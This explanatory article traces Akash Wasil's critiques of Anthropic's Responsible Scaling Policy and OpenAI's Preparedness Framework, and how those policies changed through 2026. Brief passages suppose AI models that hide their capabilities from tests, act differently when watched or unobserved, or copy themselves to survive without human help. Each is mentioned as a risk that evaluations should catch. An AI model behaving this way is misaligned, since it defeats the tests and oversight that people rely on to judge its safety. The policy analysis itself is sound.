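# Akash Wasil's critiques of AI company safety frameworks

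## Akash Wasil and the frameworks he assessed

Akash Wasil is an AI policy researcher who publicly assessed AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks from early 2023 to mid-2024. In these documents, companies say how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to what they find. He focused mostly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), adopted in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December. Most of his assessments appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, and many were comments on other people's posts.

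Wasil regards company safety frameworks as useful but insufficient by themselves, including OpenAI's, which he praised, and Anthropic's, which he criticised. He would prefer rules that bind every developer, a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and a single international project in place of competing companies.

### From mental health research to Congress

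Before moving into AI policy, Wasil studied uses of technology in mental health care as a National Science Foundation fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *Akash Wasil*, an undated Lawfare author biography. He described the move in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue with the user hath. In March 2023 he began working on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He helped draft the short CAIS statement on extinction risk that drew wide attention that spring. He also worked on CAIS's reply to a US government request for comments on AI accountability, which led him to consider what a licensing regime for the most advanced AI systems would look like, which part of government would run it, and what information the regulator would need.

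Wasil wanted to know how policymakers would react to these ideas. Of the 10 to 20 AI governance people he consulted, most thought talking to Congress was important and neglected, but one fairly prominent person told him outright not to do it. The trip was his own idea, and CAIS approved it. In May and June 2023 he held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, mostly fairly junior ones.

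The typical staffer Wasil met had many priorities and no time to learn about AI, and was glad to have someone explain what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced ones. Roughly one office in ten was thinking about introducing legislation or playing a core part in someone else's. Many staffers asked him for a draft bill, which he did not have. His reply to the government request was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished he had written something much shorter. Halfway through the trip, he started bringing a one-page summary.

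That autumn, Wasil's main complaint about RSPs was that the announcements would give policymakers too favourable an impression. He does not connect this worry to the meetings in the dialogue, but the link is a natural inference. A staffer like those he describes will read a policy's name and perhaps its summary, but is unlikely to reach the appendix on evaluations.

The meetings are weaker evidence about Congress itself. Akash cautions that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, and by his count only about four of the people he met both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. A commenter with earlier experience in Washington was harsher, arguing that many congressional offices exist largely to make visitors feel heard.

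Wasil then helped Thomas Larsen start the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that sought binding US legislation. He introduced Larsen to friendly staffers and contributed to draft legislation. He has also worked for Control AI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, though the dates are unclear. Lawfare lists him as a senior research associate at the Center for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In 2025 he became a congressional fellow. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists him with the majority staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, working on AI, semiconductors and export controls.

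### How a voluntary safety framework works

A framework of this kind is a conditional promise. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and compares the result with a threshold set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, the company applies the safeguards listed for that level of danger. If those safeguards are not ready, it stops training the model or delays its release until they are.

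In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) organised the promise around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy covers only catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Each level pairs a degree of capability with containment measures, which guard against the dangers of merely possessing the model, above all theft, and deployment measures, which guard against the dangers of letting people use it.

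| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no risk of catastrophe, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, but is too unreliable to be useful for harm | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, ways to report problems |
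| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, and that states can defeat only at significant expense | Expert attackers try to get seriously dangerous help from the system and fail |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it has either of two capabilities, or could gain one through extra work costing less than 1% of its original training cost. The first is making deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do. The second is showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% overall success rate on a list of test tasks. Anthropic included the 1% clause because a thief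 could cheaply train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The level therefore depends on what the model can do, even if it normally refuses.

The policy also requires the tests every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if that happens during a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in training technique. If a developer doubles the computing power and also finds methods that get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic estimates it from measured capability, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

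The company chose the factor of four together with a safety buffer. It aimed to have its tests trigger at E/6, where E is the level of effective compute that really worried it. A model just below E/6 at one check can grow fourfold before the next, to two thirds of E. That is still below the dangerous level and leaves some room for training to continue while the testers finish.

This arithmetic holds only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and testers can bring out everything the model can do. On the second point, Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what such models can do.

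When a test triggers, Anthropic's next step depends on whether the containment measures for the next level are ready. If they are, it switches them on and continues training. Otherwise, it pauses training and examines whether the test was too cautious. If it was, the company writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes training. If the model really is close to the next level, Anthropic resumes training only after it has defined that level and put the containment measures in place. If the model has already passed the level, the company locks down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

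Anthropic administers this procedure itself. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the board every quarter, and the board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

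Anthropic left the row in the table empty deliberately, arguing that any detailed rules for systems nobody had built would not hold up over time. It promised instead to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) added that the ASL-4 safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems, such as showing from a model's internal workings that it is unlikely to behave catastrophically. Wasil's sharpest exchange with an Anthropic employee was about how much a promise to pause is worth while that row stays empty.

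OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) follows the same logic but has different components. It rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI committed to deploying only models that score medium or below once safeguards are in place, and to developing further only those that score high or below. Its leadership makes the decisions, and its board can reverse them.

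### His writings and the people he argued with

Wasil's comments on these frameworks span about a year and a half:

- Early 2023: posts on dangerous-capability evaluations and on the burden of proof, that is, whether a developer must show that a model is safe or others must show that it is dangerous. These came before either company had published its framework.
- October and November 2023: comments on RSPs, under posts by two of their defenders, Evan Hubinger and Holden Karnofsky.
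- January 2024: a post on OpenAI's beta framework, which he liked better than Anthropic's policy, with a list of changes he wanted.
- May and June 2024: further comments on the companies' safety commitments.

No further signed comments by Wasil on these frameworks appear in the public record. TechCongress' undated biography, *Akash Wasil*, lists analysis of OpenAI's framework and of Google's approach to model evaluations among his experience, but doesn't give his verdict on either. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, as it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), so his known assessment concerns an earlier version.

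Several of the people in the 2023 debate had a stake in it, and they mostly said so. Hubinger was a safety researcher at Anthropic and disclosed that he had helped draft its policy. In his reply to critics, he stressed that his thoughts on RSPs in general were his own and not necessarily the company's. Wasil also criticised ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and came up with the general idea of an RSP. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the text of its policy, so the nonprofit was not a neutral observer of that policy either.

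Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had spent several months helping to get companies to adopt such policies. At the top of *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Greg Colbourn asked in the comments how far those interests explained why Karnofsky favoured RSPs over an immediate pause. Fortune (2025) later reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

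In the post, though, Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built such systems soon and on the current path, and wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He also thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies impose on themselves. These views make the post hard to read as a defence of business as usual. Wasil agreed with him about regulation and thanked him for saying it so plainly. They still disagreed about whether company policies were a sensible step towards such rules or a poor model for them.

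Wasil had his own ties to the Center for AI Policy, which was asking Congress for binding law. In the dialogue about his meetings, he recommended the group to donors and immediately disclosed that he was friends with Larsen and had helped the group in its early stages. The group would have had a harder time making its case if lawmakers had concluded that the companies' own policies were enough.

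## Did Anthropic's policy say when it would stop?

Wasil's main criticism of Anthropic's policy, made in an October 2023 comment on Karnofsky's post, was that it did not make clear under what conditions the company would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it continue. He gave Anthropic some credit for promising regular tests, better security and a plan for ASL-4 before it built such a system, but called these "some of the most bare minimum commitments I could've expected".

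Hubinger replied that the charge was "patently false" and that Wasil clearly hadn't read the document. He quoted four parts of it:

- The pause clause, in which Anthropic promises to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it cannot keep up with the safety procedures for the relevant level.
- The ASL-3 security requirement, under which a state could steal the model's weights only at "significant expense".
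- The ASL-3 red-teaming requirement, which Anthropic expected to take world-class experts at least many dozens of hours per topic.
- The definition of an ASL-3 model, including the 50% threshold on autonomy tasks.

Hubinger was right that the text contains conditions for a pause, though he wrote in the same reply that they would not be enough to prevent existential risk from AI. Another commenter said the "and/or" in the pause clause seemed to let Anthropic delay a release while continuing to train bigger models internally. Hubinger answered that the full policy sets separate triggers for training and deployment.

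### A condition the company can always meet

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then sided with Wasil. He thought the deployment measures were real but had no bearing on when Anthropic would stop training. He described the remaining measures, on security, as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted, however the model turned out. He took a pause to mean that Anthropic wanted to keep scaling but couldn't, and he could not picture that happening. He noted that OpenAI had promised to spend a large share of its computing power on alignment research, and that nobody would call that a commitment to pause.

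Anthropic's policy combined a condition outside the company's control with others it could meet when it chose. Test results, which depended on the model, would trigger a pause. Whether training could resume then depended mostly on Anthropic completing the security checklist and writing its own definition of ASL-4. These requirements would cost money and fix the order of the work, but Anthropic would decide when to meet them.

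Hubinger conceded much of this. He agreed that people know how to implement such security measures, so Anthropic could always unblock itself with enough time and effort, and he called the result a relatively weak commitment to pausing. He would also have accepted the statement that the policy did not yet give any conditions, apart from security, for stopping the training of new models. Because ASL-3 had a lower bound but no upper bound, it would eventually include models that could threaten humanity's existence, so a lot depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4.

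He maintained that the measures had to be in place before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, so the company would have to wait if capabilities arrived first. He also thought that merely possessing a model just over the ASL-3 line, without releasing it, posed little risk, so he considered a policy focused on theft and deployment justified. Habryka replied that the phrase "committed to a scaling pause" was barely true literally and was misleading, and the exchange ended there.

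### What Wasil would have counted as concrete

In a later comment that autumn, Wasil wrote that before reading the policy, he had heard people say Anthropic had made concrete commitments about when it would stop scaling. To him, a concrete commitment would name a test and a pass mark, or an open problem in alignment and the method for checking that someone had solved it. He assessed three of Anthropic's promises by this standard.

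Wasil found the security promise the most concrete, though he agreed with Habryka that it was unlikely to make Anthropic stop. He objected to the phrase "significant expense". He wanted the policy to state the minimum sum a state would have to spend to steal the model, and an independent group to check this by staging attacks of a stated kind. He also thought it was a bad idea to train a model that could help make biological weapons if a state could steal it, even at significant expense.

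The promise to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute was less clear about when Anthropic would stop. It set how often the company would test, but not how rigorous the tests had to be. Anthropic could decide that its tests were good enough or that it needed a long pause to develop better ones, and either decision would be consistent with the policy.

Wasil was least impressed by Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4. He wrote that the company could fulfill it by posting that ASL-4 systems can replicate on their own or do most intellectual work at a human level, and that it would align them with "Constitutional AI 2.0" (an imagined successor to its method of training models on written principles) and improve security further. He accepted that Anthropic might set demanding conditions and pause for a long time to meet them, but the policy did not require it to.

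A commenter replied that such policies are supposed to work this way. A company pauses until it meets the standard, but never needs to pause if it meets the standard early, so it has a reason to start on the safeguards now. The commenter also called the ASL-4 clause an IOU but defended it, arguing that nobody could see far enough ahead to write the rules.

Wasil accepted that definition of a conditional pause but objected to how people advertised it. In his view, if a company promises to do something fairly easy before it continues, the phrase "concrete commitments under which they would pause" may be technically accurate but still make readers too optimistic. He suggested saying more plainly that Anthropic would not scale past models that substantially raise the risk of misuse, if it could identify them, until it had better security and had published a post defining ASL-4. The commenter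 agreed with this summary but maintained that "concrete" was also accurate, which left them disagreeing about little else.

The policy's autonomy threshold came close to passing Wasil's test, although he did not single it out. It specified a set of tasks and a score of 50%. But it determined when stronger safeguards became necessary, and Wasil was asking mostly about what would allow scaling to continue.

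### The prediction market

Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would force a pause, and suggested a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. Habryka used the site Manifold to set up a play-money market on whether the security commitments in force on October 28, 2023 would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for a month or more. It soon stood at 35%. Wasil said this had moved him somewhat towards thinking the security commitment was more concrete than he had believed.

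The market's price later fell to 21% and then to 11%, with trading due to close on January 1, 2026. The market's final resolution is unclear from the public record. Habryka and Hubinger were to agree on the answer, or consult five other listed people if they disagreed. The question could stay open until Anthropic reached ASL-4 or neither Habryka nor Hubinger expected the answer to change.

Under the rules, the answer appears to be "no". Habryka told traders that he would count Anthropic's original security commitments as not having mattered if the company changed them without making them strictly stronger, and Anthropic made such changes in 2025. No month-long pause in training for security reasons had become public before then either, though Hubinger had warned that he did not know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause.

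Wasil would have learned less than he wanted to know even from a "yes". One trader expected Anthropic to find something worrying, stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and resume. The trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5%.

### A policy with "teeth"

Wasil returned to the subject in May 2024, after several AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A commenter had said that such a policy differs from other voluntary promises because it includes red lines, updates as models improve, and evaluations that hold the company to account. Wasil summarised this as a promise not to cross a given red line until the company has published a new policy and let the public scrutinise it for a set time. He added that the company should say how it will judge whether its safeguards are enough.

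He found that no existing policy met this standard. Anthropic's came closest on the red line because it required the company to publish a new version before going on to ASL-4, but he did not believe it promised the public any time to examine that version. He thought OpenAI's was slightly better on the sufficiency of safeguards. As he read them, all the policies let company leaders decide when safeguards were sufficient, without a promise to explain their reasoning. He wrote that as long as this was so, the policies lacked most of the "teeth" the commenter had described.

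The 2024 standard goes further than Wasil's 2023 test, under which a company could name an evaluation and a passing score, then change both at the last minute. The 2024 standard would require the company to show its new rule before relying on it.

### What became of the conditions

Anthropic later changed nearly everything Hubinger had cited. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers every version since the first, gives the dates and most of the reasons.

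| Promise in the 2023 policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A 50% score on autonomy tasks triggers ASL-3 safeguards | October 2024: reaching the autonomy level prompts more testing and faster preparation, and no longer triggers the safeguards by itself |
| Tests every three months and at every fourfold rise in effective compute | October 2024: three months becomes six |
| Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | March 2025: dropped |
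| ASL-3 security against theft | May 2025: narrowed, then activated; still in place under version 3 |
| Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | February 2026: replaced by promises that depend on competitors |

The autonomy threshold, the most concrete clause, was among the first that Anthropic removed. Anthropic had come to think that a model with those abilities did not need ASL-3 safeguards. If that judgement was correct, keeping the clause would have meant stopping for no good reason, which is a real drawback of the precision Wasil asked for. The October 2024 version replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. This is closer to the burden of proof Wasil wanted, but it moves away from the concreteness he asked for.

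In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. If the company had only promised to test "regularly", nobody could have shown that it was late. Anthropic also admitted in the review that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. No schedule would reveal that failing, which is close to what Wasil had worried about.

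The ASL-4 change is the most relevant to the 2023 exchange, because Hubinger had relied on that promise. He had told Habryka that Anthropic was committed to having conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it got there. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. By then the policy contained some thresholds for more advanced capabilities, but not the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 version had promised. A company spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, pointing to its defined process for updates.

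On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a flaw in those safeguards than through theft. Later that month, it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

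Hubinger's side can fairly count the launch as a success, because the policy was supposed to get safeguards ready in time and, by Anthropic's account, it did. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, later wrote that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very much like the RSP. But he also reported confusion inside the company about what the ASL-3 security standard demanded, since it could be read as either achievable and not very ambitious or ambitious and out of reach. Wasil had asked for a figure in that clause in 2023, and a figure would have settled at least part of the question.

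### Version 3

The commitment to pause remained through these revisions until 2026, at least in the policy's own summary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 (February 24, 2026) removed that language. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it will apply whatever others do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

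Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly measures or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that it was getting harder to be sure and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

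People generally understood the next levels to require protection against theft by states. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to have such protection by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He did not think Anthropic should take such a step alone. He also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that he wished the original had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

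This episode is the most telling one for Wasil's argument. In 2023 Habryka had said that the ASL-3 conditions would never really constrain Anthropic, because it could always meet them. The later conditions might well have constrained it, but Anthropic removed them before they could.

When version 3 appeared, Habryka quoted the 2023 exchange back at Hubinger. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a claim about whether the text was clear, that it was clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a different question. That is a fair defence of much of what he wrote in 2023, but it doesn't quite answer Wasil, whose complaint was about when Anthropic would "actually pause".

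Others criticized the change less harshly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company was breaking commitments, but thought it showed more integrity to do so openly than to break them quietly later. Williams and Freund viewed the new version negatively at first but came to like it more, mainly because of its public reporting. They still thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were not more worried partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also noted that an exception had weakened the promise for some time. In 2023 it covered extreme emergencies, and the second version extended it to cases where any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

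### Since version 3

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, still contains two promises to delay that depend on what its competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated that it can pause in any other circumstances.

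These clauses answer Wasil's questions about when a pause would begin and end more directly than the 2023 text did, but they cover a situation that may never arise. The policy only partly meets his 2024 standard. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead, which is the explanation he found missing. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally decide whether the case for going ahead is good enough, and Anthropic may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, which leaves the public no time to examine it first.

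On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is planned to last six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

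This is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never delay a model when doing so hurt the company. The harm so far is hard to judge, because the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic delayed the model's release, which Habryka had distinguished from halting training. Amodei said how long the delay would last, which Wasil had asked for in 2023. The condition for ending it is that Anthropic's leaders are satisfied.

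## Can voluntary frameworks weaken regulation?

Wasil thinks they can. In 2023 he expected most of the effect of RSPs, good or bad, to come from what governments made of them. He spread the argument over several comments that autumn. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Governments have limited attention and political will to spend on AI risk.
2. A company plan gives them something to point to, so they may spend it on that.
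3. The plan assumes that scaling continues until someone shows that a model is dangerous.
4. Rules built on the plan would write the same assumption into law.

If all four hold, a policy that makes one company more careful could still leave the world worse off by taking the place of a stronger rule.

### A plan for governments to point to

Wasil's example was the UK, which was about to host the first international AI safety summit. He thought its government wanted something substantial to show voters, and itself, that it was serious about AI. If companies offered it a weak plan, it could announce "look, we did the responsible thing!" That might be worse than if people worried about AI had united behind something stronger.

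The British government did take up the idea. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" to see the government advocating the approach. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR (formerly ARC Evals), cites a speech on the subject by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Neither document shows that ministers gave up a stricter plan in exchange, which is the most important part of the premise.

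Karnofsky agreed that an improvement could in principle do net harm in this way, but he disliked the strategy Wasil drew from it. He would accept the improvement, call it insufficient, and count on winning the argument about what was still missing. He thought people would agree much more easily that a measure beats the status quo than that it beats the best alternative they might otherwise have won, and that early progress usually makes later progress easier. Another commenter objected that the critics wanted people to work on something else, not to keep the status quo.

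The two also disagreed about how much was achievable. Wasil thought RSPs had made more sense before leading scientists spoke out about extinction, the Senate held hearings and a prime minister convened a summit. He also argued that when respected groups call a moratorium or a licensing regime unrealistic, they make it less likely. Karnofsky thought the world was still far from the point where campaigning for an immediate pause looked better. He denied that RSPs had absorbed much talent, saying that only a handful of people were working on them.

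Hubinger expected company policies to lead to law. His October 2023 post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, describes a plan in which companies first promise to stop at certain capabilities and governments then base "hard regulation" on those promises. He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it. He also thought companies would sign up more readily because the strictest conditions applied only to future models.

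Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, made a similar prediction and wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. Wasil agreed that governments find it easier to require what an industry already does, but he worried about which rule they would copy.

### Who has to prove what

In *Shifting the burden of proof* (April 2023), Wasil had already called for developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which a government or government-approved body would review. He complained that some people working on evaluations instead put the burden on testers, so that everyone treats a model as safe if the testers find no danger. He had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals couldn't find anything wrong with it.

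He gave three main reasons. First, the worst outcome is the permanent loss of humanity's future, while caution would delay safe AI by some years or decades. Second, tests may miss the danger, because the science is young and a model with a reason to deceive people might hide what it can do. Third, developers have more money, expertise and access to the models than any outside auditor, so they are better placed to carry the burden.

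Wasil compared his proposal to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes drug companies run trials and wait for approval at each phase. One commenter replied that the FDA has often kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and suggested aviation as a better model. Another equated the proposal with a ban on AI development, and Wasil answered that requiring evidence beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban. The commenter replied that a ban was still the most obvious reading, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The one example of sufficient evidence in Wasil's post was a full or nearly full understanding of how a model makes decisions, which no developer was close to having.

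*Affirmative safety* (2024), which Wasil co-authored, makes a more exact proposal. A regulator would list the risks it cares about and set an acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their activities stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. The paper doesn't give a time period for these probabilities. Its precedents include nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

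The technical evidence could come from three places:

- **The model's outputs.** In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to satisfy the novice.
- **The model's internals.** A developer could be given 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, an unknown number of them trained to misbehave when nobody is watching, and have to pick those out.
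- **The training process.** A developer might use a method with mathematical guarantees about the models it produces.

The authors add evidence about the organisation, such as its security and emergency plans. They borrow here from the companies, citing Anthropic's promise on theft of model weights and OpenAI's procedure for rushing warnings to its leaders, and propose that government officials also check the security and receive the warnings. In 2023 Wasil had written that he didn't want regulators to use the RSP approach as a building block, but by 2024 he was willing to use some of its parts.

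### One model under two rules

Suppose a company trains a model and tests whether it can help make biological weapons, break into computer networks or copy itself. The model scores below the danger threshold every time, but the company can't explain why the model behaves as it does or show that it performed as well as it could on the tests.

A rule that allows scaling until someone finds danger lets the company keep scaling until the next round of tests, whereas *Affirmative safety* requires it to stop. The test results count towards its safety case, but the company must also show that the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

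If testers run n independent, representative trials and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing through testing alone that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the calculation doesn't hold if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

One commenter told Wasil that good RSPs already put the burden on the company, because it has to check for danger before it goes ahead. The commenter considered "we tested the model and it isn't capable of this" a safety argument in itself. They put the overall risk below 1% as long as Anthropic could truthfully make that argument, but expected the argument to fail eventually.

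This is a good reply for a model that is clearly too weak to do serious harm, and the two rules hardly differ in that case. They differ more once a model scores near the threshold or might be able to fake a low score. The two sides also disagreed about how much safety is enough. A 1% risk is a thousand times the paper's illustrative limit for losing control of AI.

Karnofsky asked how heavy a burden Wasil had in mind. He had no idea how any company could rule out that someone would steal its model and later make it dangerous with techniques not yet invented, so he considered requiring this equivalent to an immediate pause. He thought a lighter burden might be compatible with the work on RSPs.

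*Affirmative safety* largely supports him. It concedes that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that formal guarantees for the most advanced models were rare. A regulator who enforced the paper's strictest limits in 2024 would probably have stopped the training of more capable models. Wasil might not mind, since he had written that the world might need to pause for decades, but it makes his rule much harder to justify as ordinary risk management.

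A commenter who agreed that putting the burden of proof on scaling was safer and probably appropriate also objected that the rule could be circular. Developers may be able to gather evidence of safety only by building the models that the rule forbids until they have that evidence. The paper includes a partial answer, an OpenAI experiment in which a model the size of GPT-2 supervised the training of the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman system. Such experiments don't require building the forbidden model, but they provide evidence only by analogy.

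Claude Opus 4 is a real counterpart to the invented model. Anthropic launched it with ASL-3 safeguards when it could not show that the risk was low. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that after nine months and a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He expected this uncertainty to last a long time. While it lasts, the outcome depends on where the burden of proof lies, so Wasil's premise about that burden is more important than it looked in 2023. However, Anthropic acted without waiting for proof of danger, which counts against his description of the frameworks.

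### The word "responsible"

Wasil also complained that supporters were overselling RSPs. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he called it the clearest account of RSPs so far but expected policymakers to come away with a misleadingly good impression of them. He suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which people promote a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. He would have been more sympathetic if supporters had endorsed a moratorium or a licensing regime and offered RSPs as something useful in the meantime.

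Hubinger agreed. He was glad people were pushing for strong measures and did not think RSPs were all the world needed. But he kept his title, arguing that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind some condition for ending it and should campaign to get that condition into RSPs. Another commenter said the phrase "done right" implied that everyone else was doing it wrong. Hubinger answered that he meant RSPs were the most effective way he knew to pause.

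ARC Evals changed more. Its original post presented RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who want moratoriums and people who think it is too early to worry. It called them one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe and did not warn that they would be insufficient. On October 26, 2023, ARC Evals replaced "pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal" and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". In a footnote, METR attributes the new paragraph to readers who worried that RSPs would be treated as such a substitute. It doesn't name them, but Wasil had made the complaint publicly.

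Wasil repeated his criticism under Karnofsky's post, which appeared the day after the edit, so the criticism no longer fitted the edited version. Karnofsky accepted that early communications, including this one, could have stressed the point more, but maintained that almost no supporters of RSPs had ever seen them as a substitute for law.

Wasil also disliked the name, which he thought sounded as if it "came out of a propaganda department". Karnofsky was inclined to agree that another name would be better. Christiano thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but conceded that people could reasonably refuse to call a private company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1% risk of extinction. Wasil thought the tenfold estimate was crazy, and feared that policymakers who heard it would conclude the problem was nearly solved.

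In May 2024, Wasil suggested calling all such documents "voluntary safety commitments". A commenter objected that the term was too broad, since it would also cover a company that promised excellent security by 2026 without naming any capability that would make it stop, which is nothing like an RSP. The commenter added that even a sceptic should want a separate name, to distinguish these policies from better ones that might come later. Wasil replied "Consider me convinced" and conceded that a specific name was needed, though not that it should be "RSP".

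He still suspected that supporters presented RSPs differently to people in AI safety than to governments. He wrote that they privately described RSPs as strong commitments that would inspire strong regulation, but that the published documents were weak. He gave no examples, and in 2023 he had labelled a similar remark about ARC Evals' private advocacy as speculation based on rumour. The charge is hard to assess without knowing what supporters said in private.

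### Anthropic and SB 1047

In 2024, Wasil compared the companies' frameworks with a paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and governments to be ready to license the most capable systems. He had not seen a company framework nearly as clear about the need for regulation.

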